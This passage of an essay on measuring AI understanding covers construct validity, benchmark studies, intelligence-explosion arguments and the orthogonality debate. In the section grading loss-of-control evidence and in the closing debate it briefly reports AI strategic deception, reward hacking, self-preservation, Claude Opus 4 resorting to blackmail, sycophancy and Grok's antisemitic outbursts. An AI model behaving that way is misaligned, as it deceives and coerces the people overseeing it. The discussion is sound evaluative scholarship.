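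Altering the activity is a better test because it shows an effect on the answers, but only for the task being tested. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on Othello and then gave them new tasks that depended on the board. The networks made little use of the board in these tasks. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' experiment, because a model can use a representation of the board to choose legal moves and make little use of it for anything else. Whether such a model "understands the board" depends on whether the speaker means that it uses the board to choose legal moves or that it also uses the board for other tasks.

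Worse mechanisms can also outweigh a good one in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some principled and some shallow. When a version of Claude added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated a total of about 92 while others worked out the final digits, and together they produced the right answer. Other researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed it.

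This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model by finding the right mechanism inside it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about people. We might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapply it, even if a scan showed that their brain encodes it. Finding the mechanism is better evidence that a model *can* reason correctly than that it *will*.

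### Whether looking inside adds testable content

An internal criterion also needs an operational definition. "The model represents the board" might mean that a probe of a stated type reads at least 98% of squares correctly, and that in at least 90% of trials, altering the model's representation of one square changes its moves to fit. Someone has to choose the type of probe, the size of the alteration and the two pass marks, and these choices can determine whether the model passes, as the switch from "black" to "mine" did. Defining understanding as passing this test would still leave us choosing a test, only now of the model's internals instead of its behavior. The definition would rule out nothing by itself, just as with a single algebra test.

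Chen and colleagues ask whether the two accounts might converge in practice, since anyone who designs a test of generalisation has to decide which features of a situation matter and which can vary. Vafa and colleagues' experiment, for example, measured outputs, but to choose forces as the test, the researchers needed a view about what a model of orbits should contain.

The accounts still imply different observations, but ordinary tests don't reveal them because they never alter the system between questions. Halving the value of *g* inside EQUATION halves every distance it gives, including distances for times that nobody has tried. In LOOK-UP, halving the entry for two seconds changes only the answer for two seconds. Block's machine behaves like LOOK-UP, because altering one reply on the tape affects only the conversations that reach it. So the claim that the machine merely retrieves its answers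 has testable consequences, even though its unaltered answers are indistinguishable from a thinker's for an hour.

Evidence about a model's internal workings could help a hospital judge how the model will handle a drug too new to appear in last year's prescriptions. Some drugs are dangerous together because one blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the other. Suppose a supplier claims that its prescription checker works out such dangers from the enzymes, not just from memorized pairs of drugs. If so, altering the model's internal representation of one enzyme should change its verdicts on many pairs that involve that enzyme and leave most other verdicts alone. If the verdict on only one pair changes, the supplier is probably wrong about how the model works. If the alteration has the predicted effect, the hospital has some reason to expect the model to handle a new drug correctly once the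 model is given the enzyme that the drug blocks. The hospital should still test the model on the new drug, because the model might rely on a shallower mechanism in that case.

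## The case for several imperfect tests

Whether examiners define understanding by outputs or by internal workings, they have to choose a test, and any test can mislead them. Psychologists have long had the same problem with anger and anxiety. They call such a property a construct, meaning that they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from several measurements. If understanding is a construct, no single test defines it, and a claim about it depends on how the results of different tests fit together.

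### One temperature or many

Bridgman's rule gave every measuring procedure its own concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Hempel's 1966 objection that this would fragment science, creating "a proliferation of concepts" of length, temperature and everything else that would be unmanageable in practice and endless in principle. Hempel thought that science aims at a simple, unified account of what people observe, and he pictured its concepts as knots in a net, tied together by empirical laws. For example, one law says that iron expands as its temperature rises. If a mercury thermometer and an electrical one measured different things, physicists would need two such laws, and neither would give them any reason to expect the other.

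The same would happen to "understands biology" if it had a separate meaning for each exam. Someone might suspect that models that understand biology better give fewer dangerous answers about it. They would then have a separate hypothesis for each exam, and a result on one exam would be no evidence about the others.

Keeping a single concept also lets a later test correct an earlier one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the history of temperature as an example. People first called things hot because they felt hot. They then found that mercury in a tube rose and fell roughly in step with that feeling. Observers agreed well about the mercury, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Physicists later explained the link between heat and the mercury's expansion by the motion of particles too small to see. If "hot"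 had meant only "feels hot to the touch", no thermometer could have corrected a judgment made by touch.

Cronbach and Meehl add that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure measures both. Bridgman's condition for sharing a name can't be checked here because the two procedures never both apply, so only a theory justifies the shared name. According to Michigan Tech's lecture notes, Hempel concluded from cases like this that no finite list of procedures gives the meaning of a theoretical term, because the principles that connect a theory to observation keep yielding new tests. Anyone who claims that a machine built ten years from now will "understand" something needs such principles, because today's exams may not suit that machine.

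### Sweating palms

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists who had no criterion they fully trusted. Their paper popularized the term "construct validity", which means the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about the construct the test is supposed to measure.

In one of their examples, scores on a test called X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) That is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival could say that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

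These interpretations lead to different predictions about other measurements. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and career aims, but it hardly does. Cronbach and Meehl think that results like these would justify substantial confidence that X measures anxiety proneness, provided that the current theory of anxiety explains the observed correlations and doesn't predict any that are missing.

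Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and other constructs. The network gives the construct its meaning, so a construct with few known laws has a loose meaning. They admit that we won't be able to say exactly what anxiety is until we know all the laws about it.

For the hospital's prescription checker, a small network for "understands drug interactions" might consist of these predictions:

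- A model that understands them flags dangerous pairs that are not on the supplier's test.
- It gives the same verdict when a drug appears under its brand name.
- It handles a new drug correctly when told which enzyme the drug blocks.
- Altering its internal representation of an enzyme changes its verdicts on many pairs that involve that enzyme.
- Changing the patient's surname makes no difference.

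Four of these predictions concern outputs and one concerns internal workings. An examiner testing for a construct can use both kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers as well as comparing their scores. They also wrote that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test may still be a good one, but if only the score rises, the test has poor validity. A supplier that trains its model on questions like the ones in the test should expect the hospital to check whether the model's work on the wards has improved along with its score.

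They also point out that people validate a particular inference from a test score, rather than validating the test itself. For example, a high score on common drug pairs could be good evidence that a model will flag common pairs but weak evidence that it will cope with a new drug.

### Agreeing and coming apart

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out together two checks on a construct that later became standard. Different ways of measuring the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different things should agree less (discriminant validity).

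People often forget the check on whether measures of different things come apart, but it has sunk well-known tests. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike studied the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose parts were supposed to measure a talent for dealing with people. He compared them with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged some of his correlations to match up similar tasks:

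| Part of the social intelligence test | Correlation with the other two social parts | Correlation with the most similar part of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for names and faces | 0.30 and 0.23 | 0.31 (learning ability) |
| Sense of humour | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.48 (comprehension) |
| Recognising mental states | 0.23 and 0.31 | 0.47 (vocabulary) |

Each social part correlates more strongly with an ordinary test (right-hand column) than with the other social parts. The correlations of about 0.3 among the social parts therefore don't support a separate social intelligence, though on their own they might have seemed to offer modest support.

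Tests can also agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1937 experiment that measured hunger and thirst in rats, once with an obstruction box and once with an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with the wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. Hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel results apparently depended more on how rats behave in wheels than on hunger. Green's similar complaint, that Tolman's electrified grid mixed hunger with tolerance of shock, could not have been checked with one drive and one device, but it can be with two of each.

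The checks yield a degree of validity rather than a yes or no. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity that correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, where "creativity" means something independent of knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in scores that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with solving practical puzzles, which are somewhat relevant to creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower limit on the share that creativity explains. Creativity would therefore account for between 36% and 84% of the variation, and more studies would narrow the range.

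### Fifty-six benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to apply both checks to their own tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmark papers use many different phrases for what their benchmarks measure, so the researchers first grouped the benchmarks under shared labels. The 39 safety benchmarks fell under seven labels, such as "bias" and "refusal", and the 17 capability benchmarks fell under four, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge".

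Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues leave open whether some of the benchmarks are bad or "bias" covers several properties that different benchmarks measure well. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence about scores on the others, and a company that calls its model "unbiased" because of one score has claimed too much.

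Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. A reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark, which suggests that the labels don't pick out separate abilities. This finding calls for caution because the open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. The biggest probably beat the smallest at nearly everything, which alone would make different benchmarks rank the models similarly. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, the taller children also know more words because they are older, even though height and vocabulary are different things. Comparing models of similar size would be a stricter test.

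BBQ-accuracy has the same problem as the social intelligence test. It is supposed to measure bias, but its rankings correlate more strongly with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues report that it is often the only bias benchmark in companies' recent model releases. They also found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, agreed better than benchmarks with the same label, much as measurements of the two drives agreed when both were taken with the activity wheel.

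### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

Exams work on people partly because people go wrong in predictable ways. Suppose a teacher knows that pupils who misunderstand the haiku think either that its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. The teacher can show them a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and ask whether it is a haiku. Only pupils who have understood will say no, so one question is enough. But suppose a model calls a poem a haiku if and only if the poem mentions a frog. If the teacher's poem doesn't mention one, the model also says no and passes.

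*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. If models can misinterpret the concept only in the ways people can, a keystone tests models as well as it tests people. But if models can misinterpret it in ways that people never do, a model can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding".

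"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" compared how models define concepts with how they use them, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a concept has understood it. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "analogy" and "sunk cost fallacy". They then had to say whether given examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the psychology examples, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

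The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the generation questions, 40% of the editing questions and about 27.5% of the classification questions. The classification result is reported as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one example, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

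The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the percentages, but it matters only for models that misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. Its weakest premise may be that people who can define a concept can also use it. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a simple game, which suggests that a definition was never a keystone for people either. The gap between defining a concept and using it would still be a reason not to judge models by their definitions, but it would be less specific to machines.

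Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. This sampling argument, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham rely on, still holds. But the inference from exam questions to a different kind of task fails, and only testing models on both kinds of task reveals this. If "understands" applies to both defining a concept and using it, the results refute the prediction that a model will pass both or fail both.

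### How benchmarks define what they measure

Nobody can check whether a benchmark measures its construct if its makers never say what the construct is. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the summary in Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measure what they claim to. A test can be good before anybody has shown that it is, so Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that these flaws make many benchmarks largely useless. But a buyer has no reason to assume that a benchmark is good when nobody has shown it.

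Another difficulty with safety benchmarks is that their makers usually want to know about harm but measure something else. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for known types of risk with prompts fixed in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

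A pass rate can be accurate and still be a bad measure of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, the refusal rates look similar, at 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hateful or toxic content. But requests in the hateful or toxic category were nearly three times as common, so the formula gives about 69 unrefused requests per million for that category and 11 for self-harm. These counts still don't measure how badly each answer would hurt someone, so they don't show which category is more dangerous.

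### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Weak tests matter most for the claims with the largest consequences. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI systems, meaning that developers could no longer reliably predict or steer what the systems do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make this more likely, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself and keeping the copies running without help).

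Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise beyond the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study marked "insufficient" on any of these criteria counted as speculative, regardless of its result. Studies with mostly "caution" marks could support only a weak conclusion, and a strong conclusion required mostly "reasonable" marks.

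Six properties were rated "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), self-preservation and strategic deception. The evidence on autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

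The labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Most rate the evidence as weak because the studies have limitations, not because researchers looked for dangerous behaviour and failed to find it. For example, a model that deceives its overseers in an experiment may be pursuing a goal, or it may be continuing a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. The studies also cover only systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the newest ones.

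The verdict on situational awareness depends heavily on how strictly one marks the studies. It becomes "highly implausible" under harsher marking and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous marking, even though the models' behaviour is the same in each case. Markers have to decide whether a model's correct answers about itself show that it has self-knowledge or only that it has memorised text about models, which is a question about construct validity.

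No study received a high mark for generalising to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, since responsible researchers can't release a system to find out whether it spreads. If so, the evidence will have to come from several indirect tests.

### Two measures of AI speeding up research

Two accurate measurements can also seem to conflict. Suppose an AI company reports that its latest model led 25% of its research work in August, up from 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the company used its own models to judge whether a person or a model had led each piece of it. Yet when the company measures the pace of its research, it finds no sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI.

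The share measures who directs the work, and the pace measures how quickly results arrive. A little arithmetic shows that both findings can be true. Suppose that the 25% is a share of working time, that the model now does that part instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. The research then takes 75% of its former time, so the pace rises by a factor of

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

which is well short of doubling. The model would have to eliminate half of the working time to double the pace in this way. It may of course also speed up work that people lead, so 1.33 isn't a ceiling. Nor does the absence of a doubling mean the absence of a speed-up, since a company working 50% faster would report the same thing.

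The rise in the share is therefore weak evidence that AI is accelerating the company's research. The share would rise if the model were saving researchers a great deal of time, but it would also rise if they handed over tasks and spent the time saved checking the results. Using the company's own models as raters may also add a method effect. If the models apply too loose a standard for what counts as leading, the share is too high, and if the model used in August applied a looser standard than the one used in February, part of the rise came from the change of rater. Researchers could test this by rating a sample of the same work.

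Measuring the pace is also harder because attributing a change to AI requires a comparison with the same months of research without AI, which the company does not have. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. California collected reports of disengagements during road tests, but companies tested on different routes under different conditions, so the counts, even if accurate, do not show whose cars are safer. Someone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up a company's research should ask for both measures rather than accept the share as a substitute for the pace.

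### Blaming the test

The last few examples raise a serious objection. Someone defending a claim about a construct can find fault with any test that goes against it. Suppose the prescription checker does well on drug pairs and badly on new drugs. The supplier might say that the new-drug test is a poor measure of understanding, that understanding drug interactions never included new drugs, or that someone typed in the wrong enzymes. Any of these could be true. But if the supplier may pick one of these explanations after every failure, no result can count against the claim, and having many tests makes the claim harder to refute than having one.

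Cronbach and Meehl saw the problem. They list the same possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory around the construct is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. They also knew that tough-minded colleagues would fear that construct validity "opens the door to nonconfirmable test claims". Their answer was to attach conditions to its use:

- *State the network publicly.* If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only open attacks, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Others must be able to see which predictions follow from the claim and reject the theory if they disagree.
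- *Repeat a faulty experiment properly.* A specific fault is a reason to run the study again, and not a reason to count the prediction as confirmed.
- *Gather fresh data after any change.* Someone who revises the test or the theory has to check the new version on data that did not prompt the revision, normally before publishing it. Popper made a similar demand of people who rescue a theory by changing a definition.
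- *Report failures, and give way if they recur.* Nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct when its predictions go on failing.

Cronbach and Meehl don't say how many failures are too many. They write that a single sound contrary finding is enough "to wash a whole theoretical structure away", but elsewhere they let an investigator keep the construct and repair the theory. These positions can be reconciled. If a theory, a test and an experimental set-up together imply a result that doesn't occur, the combination is refuted, even though nobody yet knows which part or parts are wrong.

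Using several tests helps to decide whether the model or a test is at fault, provided that people state in advance how often each test is wrong. Suppose the hospital uses six tests, and each wrongly fails one in ten of the models that understand drug interactions. If the errors are independent, a model that understands has a 47% chance of failing at least one test, so a single failure is little reason to reject it. Its chance of failing four or more is only about 1 in 800. A supplier who blames the tests after its model fails four of them is therefore claiming that something very unlikely happened.

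The calculation no longer holds if the tests share a weakness. A model could fail six multiple-choice exams for the same trivial reason, such as putting its answers in the wrong format, or pass all six and still be useless on a hospital ward. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for methods as different as possible.

Even with these commitments, developers have some freedom to keep a promising construct while they look for a better theory or test. Cronbach and Meehl allow this as a gamble in research but not as a basis for practical decisions. After a properly conducted negative result, people who only use the test should stop relying on it until somebody has resolved the problem. The supplier can keep investigating why its model failed, but in the meantime the hospital should not rely on the supplier's test to approve the model for its wards.

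## Arguments about superintelligence and about machines that do not understand

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test one the way a hospital tests a prescription checker, but people still make confident claims about what one would do. The best-known argument for alarm starts by defining a very intelligent machine, and a well-known argument for reassurance starts by denying that computers are intelligent at all. Part of each argument follows from the meanings of words, and part is a prediction that could be wrong. Only the predictions matter for safety, but the two parts are easy to confuse.

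### Good's argument, line by line

The statistician I. J. Good, a former codebreaker at Bletchley Park, gave the argument for alarm its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
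3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first line is a definition, so it can't be false, and it doesn't imply that anyone will ever build the machine. Hardly anyone would dispute the second. The third line then follows, at least if "better" means better than any person could design. Good can conclude that the machine could improve on *itself* only if he also assumes that a better machine is possible and that one person could have designed the first one. A large team with powerful computers might build a machine that designs better than any one person but not better than the whole team.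 The gap is small, and most people who accept the first two lines will accept the third.

The fourth line is different, because a machine can design a better successor without starting an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their models use an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%.

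Suppose that every machine designs a better one, and that the first fourfold improvement takes a year. If the elasticity stays constant, the next ones take this long:

| Fourfold improvement | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Third | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Fourth | 8 years | 1 year | 6 weeks |

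With an elasticity of 0.5, a technology that is four times better improves twice as fast, but it has four times as far to go before it quadruples again, so the next step takes twice as long. With an elasticity of 1.5, it improves eight times as fast, so the next step takes half as long. In the right-hand column, infinitely many fourfold improvements would fit into two years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real machine could have infinite capabilities, so the elasticity would have to fall eventually, but a period of acceleration could still be very important.

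Good's third line is true in all three columns, and his fourth is true in only one. Which column describes AI research is a question about the world. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues report, the elasticity has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI might be an exception because better AI can itself help with the research. In their basic model, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power, if

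*s* + *a* × *b* > 1

where *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for further improvements, *a* is the percentage by which 1% more efficient algorithms raise AI capability, and *b* is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI speeds up the search. To take some invented numbers, if *s* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI becomes twice as helpful to researchers, so that *b* is 1.6, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

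The real numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report suggests that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would multiply productivity by about 4, while gains of 9% would multiply it by about 2.4.

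So the feedback doesn't seem strong enough yet, but Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate depends on engineers' reports, which may be wrong in either direction. The feedback could also weaken again if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, or if AI helps with only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from "broad" capabilities that affect the rest of the economy. An acceleration confined to narrow capabilities would not leave human intelligence far behind in Good's sense.

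Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", but his argument is more useful without the word. AI companies could use their own data to test the claim that "each extra point will soon raise research productivity by more than 15%", which may prove true or false.

Good also predicted that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, a page on an anonymous website about failed predictions. Nobody did, which counts a little against Good as a forecaster, since "more probable than not" could mean only slightly better than even odds. It doesn't count against his claim that an explosion would follow if somebody did build the machine.

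### Two senses of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Good's idea to a wide audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". His definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is vague, because he doesn't say how much "greatly" is or which domains "virtually all" leaves out. But danger is not part of it. A machine could meet the definition and harm nobody, so the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous is not true by definition.

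A more serious charge is that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

- *Premise 1:* People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- *Premise 2:* An AI could combine any goal with any degree of intelligence. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
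- *Conclusion:* Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning a risk of extinction.

They think both premises are true if read charitably, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first is about general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. Bostrom explained the orthogonality thesis in terms of instrumental reasoning, and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is also instrumental. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

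Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt the second, because people with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand could realize that this was a poor way to live, and a machine that far exceeded people in every domain should be able to realize it too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but poses no existential risk, and they don't see how a program that only finds good moves on a board would start to consider the world outside the board.

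Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He considers a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and supposes that it starts to wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its present goal, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips. The answer is usually to keep the goal it has. The machine does reflect on its goal, but the reflection doesn't change anything.

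Müller and Cannon thought it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing superintelligence would realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, but would never realise that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider both ideas without concluding that both are true. Greater intelligence makes a person less likely, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a machine that cares only about Go will correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad so long as it wins just as many games. He admits that the matter is less clear if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals.

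Much of this disagreement is about what it means to exceed people at ethical reasoning, which is presumably one of the domains in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It could mean giving better answers to ethical questions or acting on those answers. A historian can explain what a monk's vow of poverty requires without feeling any need to follow it herself. If Bostrom's definition requires only better answers, a superintelligence could write excellent moral philosophy and still pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

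So Häggström seems right that the argument can work with a single sense of "intelligence". But part of his reply comes close to being true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why such a clever machine couldn't work out that protecting ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". On that understanding of "goal", no machine can be persuaded to give up its final goal because another was worthier, since any machine that seemed to do so would count as having had a different goal all along.

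That leaves open whether the machines people actually build will have final goals of this fixed kind. Häggström himself doubts whether people have final goals at all. A system that learned from human writing might have goals as changeable as people's, or it might not. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle this, because it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

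### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

In a June 2022 essay for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the broader complaint that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular or mystical (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). For example, "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" undefined. Pinker preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that people will build better and better gadgets but not an all-purpose superintelligence.

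This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by goals and environments, and they add up an agent's results across many of them. A system could in principle do well at nearly all the goals people care about, and whether anybody can build one is an engineering question.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. He offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with similarly fast copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, it would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson thought nearly everyone would call such machines superintelligent.

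Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and reaching this opinion in seconds instead of years would not have made it wiser. Pinker also argued that speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold, because somebody still has to run the clinical trials and build the particle accelerators. That is a good argument against very rapid progress, and Cunningham and colleagues describe similar bottlenecks. But in making it, Pinker assumes that people can understand the claim well enough to debate whether it is true.

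The next month Pinker clarified his objection. According to Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he said that anyone could define "superintelligence", just as anyone can define "perpetual motion machine", and could even recognise one. He called it incoherent because he thought it could not physically exist, and compared it to Superman's powers. Aaronson noticed that this was a different objection. Whether we could recognise something is a separate question from whether it could exist, since we could recognise a perpetual motion machine even though it is physically impossible.

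Pinker's second position is better because evidence could refute it. If he means that nobody will ever build a machine that surpasses people at everything important, one such machine would prove him wrong.

### The charge that no evidence could count against the alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an extreme version of the warning about superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of acting on those preferences.

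In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply on behalf of Mechanize, their AI company, to critics who say that its work will destroy the world. They object that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain their concepts through parables and rarely define them precisely.

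A claim can be untestable because it is vague or because it is about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Clarifying the claim fixes the first problem, but the second may remain until the machine is built.

| Claim | Are the terms clear? | When could an observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models have alien drives. | No | Now, once somebody says what counts as alien |
| Any superintelligence trained by today's methods would kill everyone. | Partly, since "superintelligence" needs a threshold | When somebody has built one |
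| A superintelligence will exist some day. | Partly, for the same reason | Never, without a deadline |
| One more point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. | Yes, once people agree how to measure productivity | Now |

More examples will not settle the argument over whether AI behaviour is "alien", because the two sides have not agreed on a test for the word. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit their theory, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, ChatGPT becoming very sycophantic after an update, and the chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues accept that these events happened but answer that all of the behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. S.K., who posted a point-by-point reply to the essay under those initials, argues that Grok had been instructed not to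 avoid politically incorrect claims, and that hardly any person would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentions that GPT-4o and some versions of Claude showed a fascination with spirals, which nobody has fully explained.

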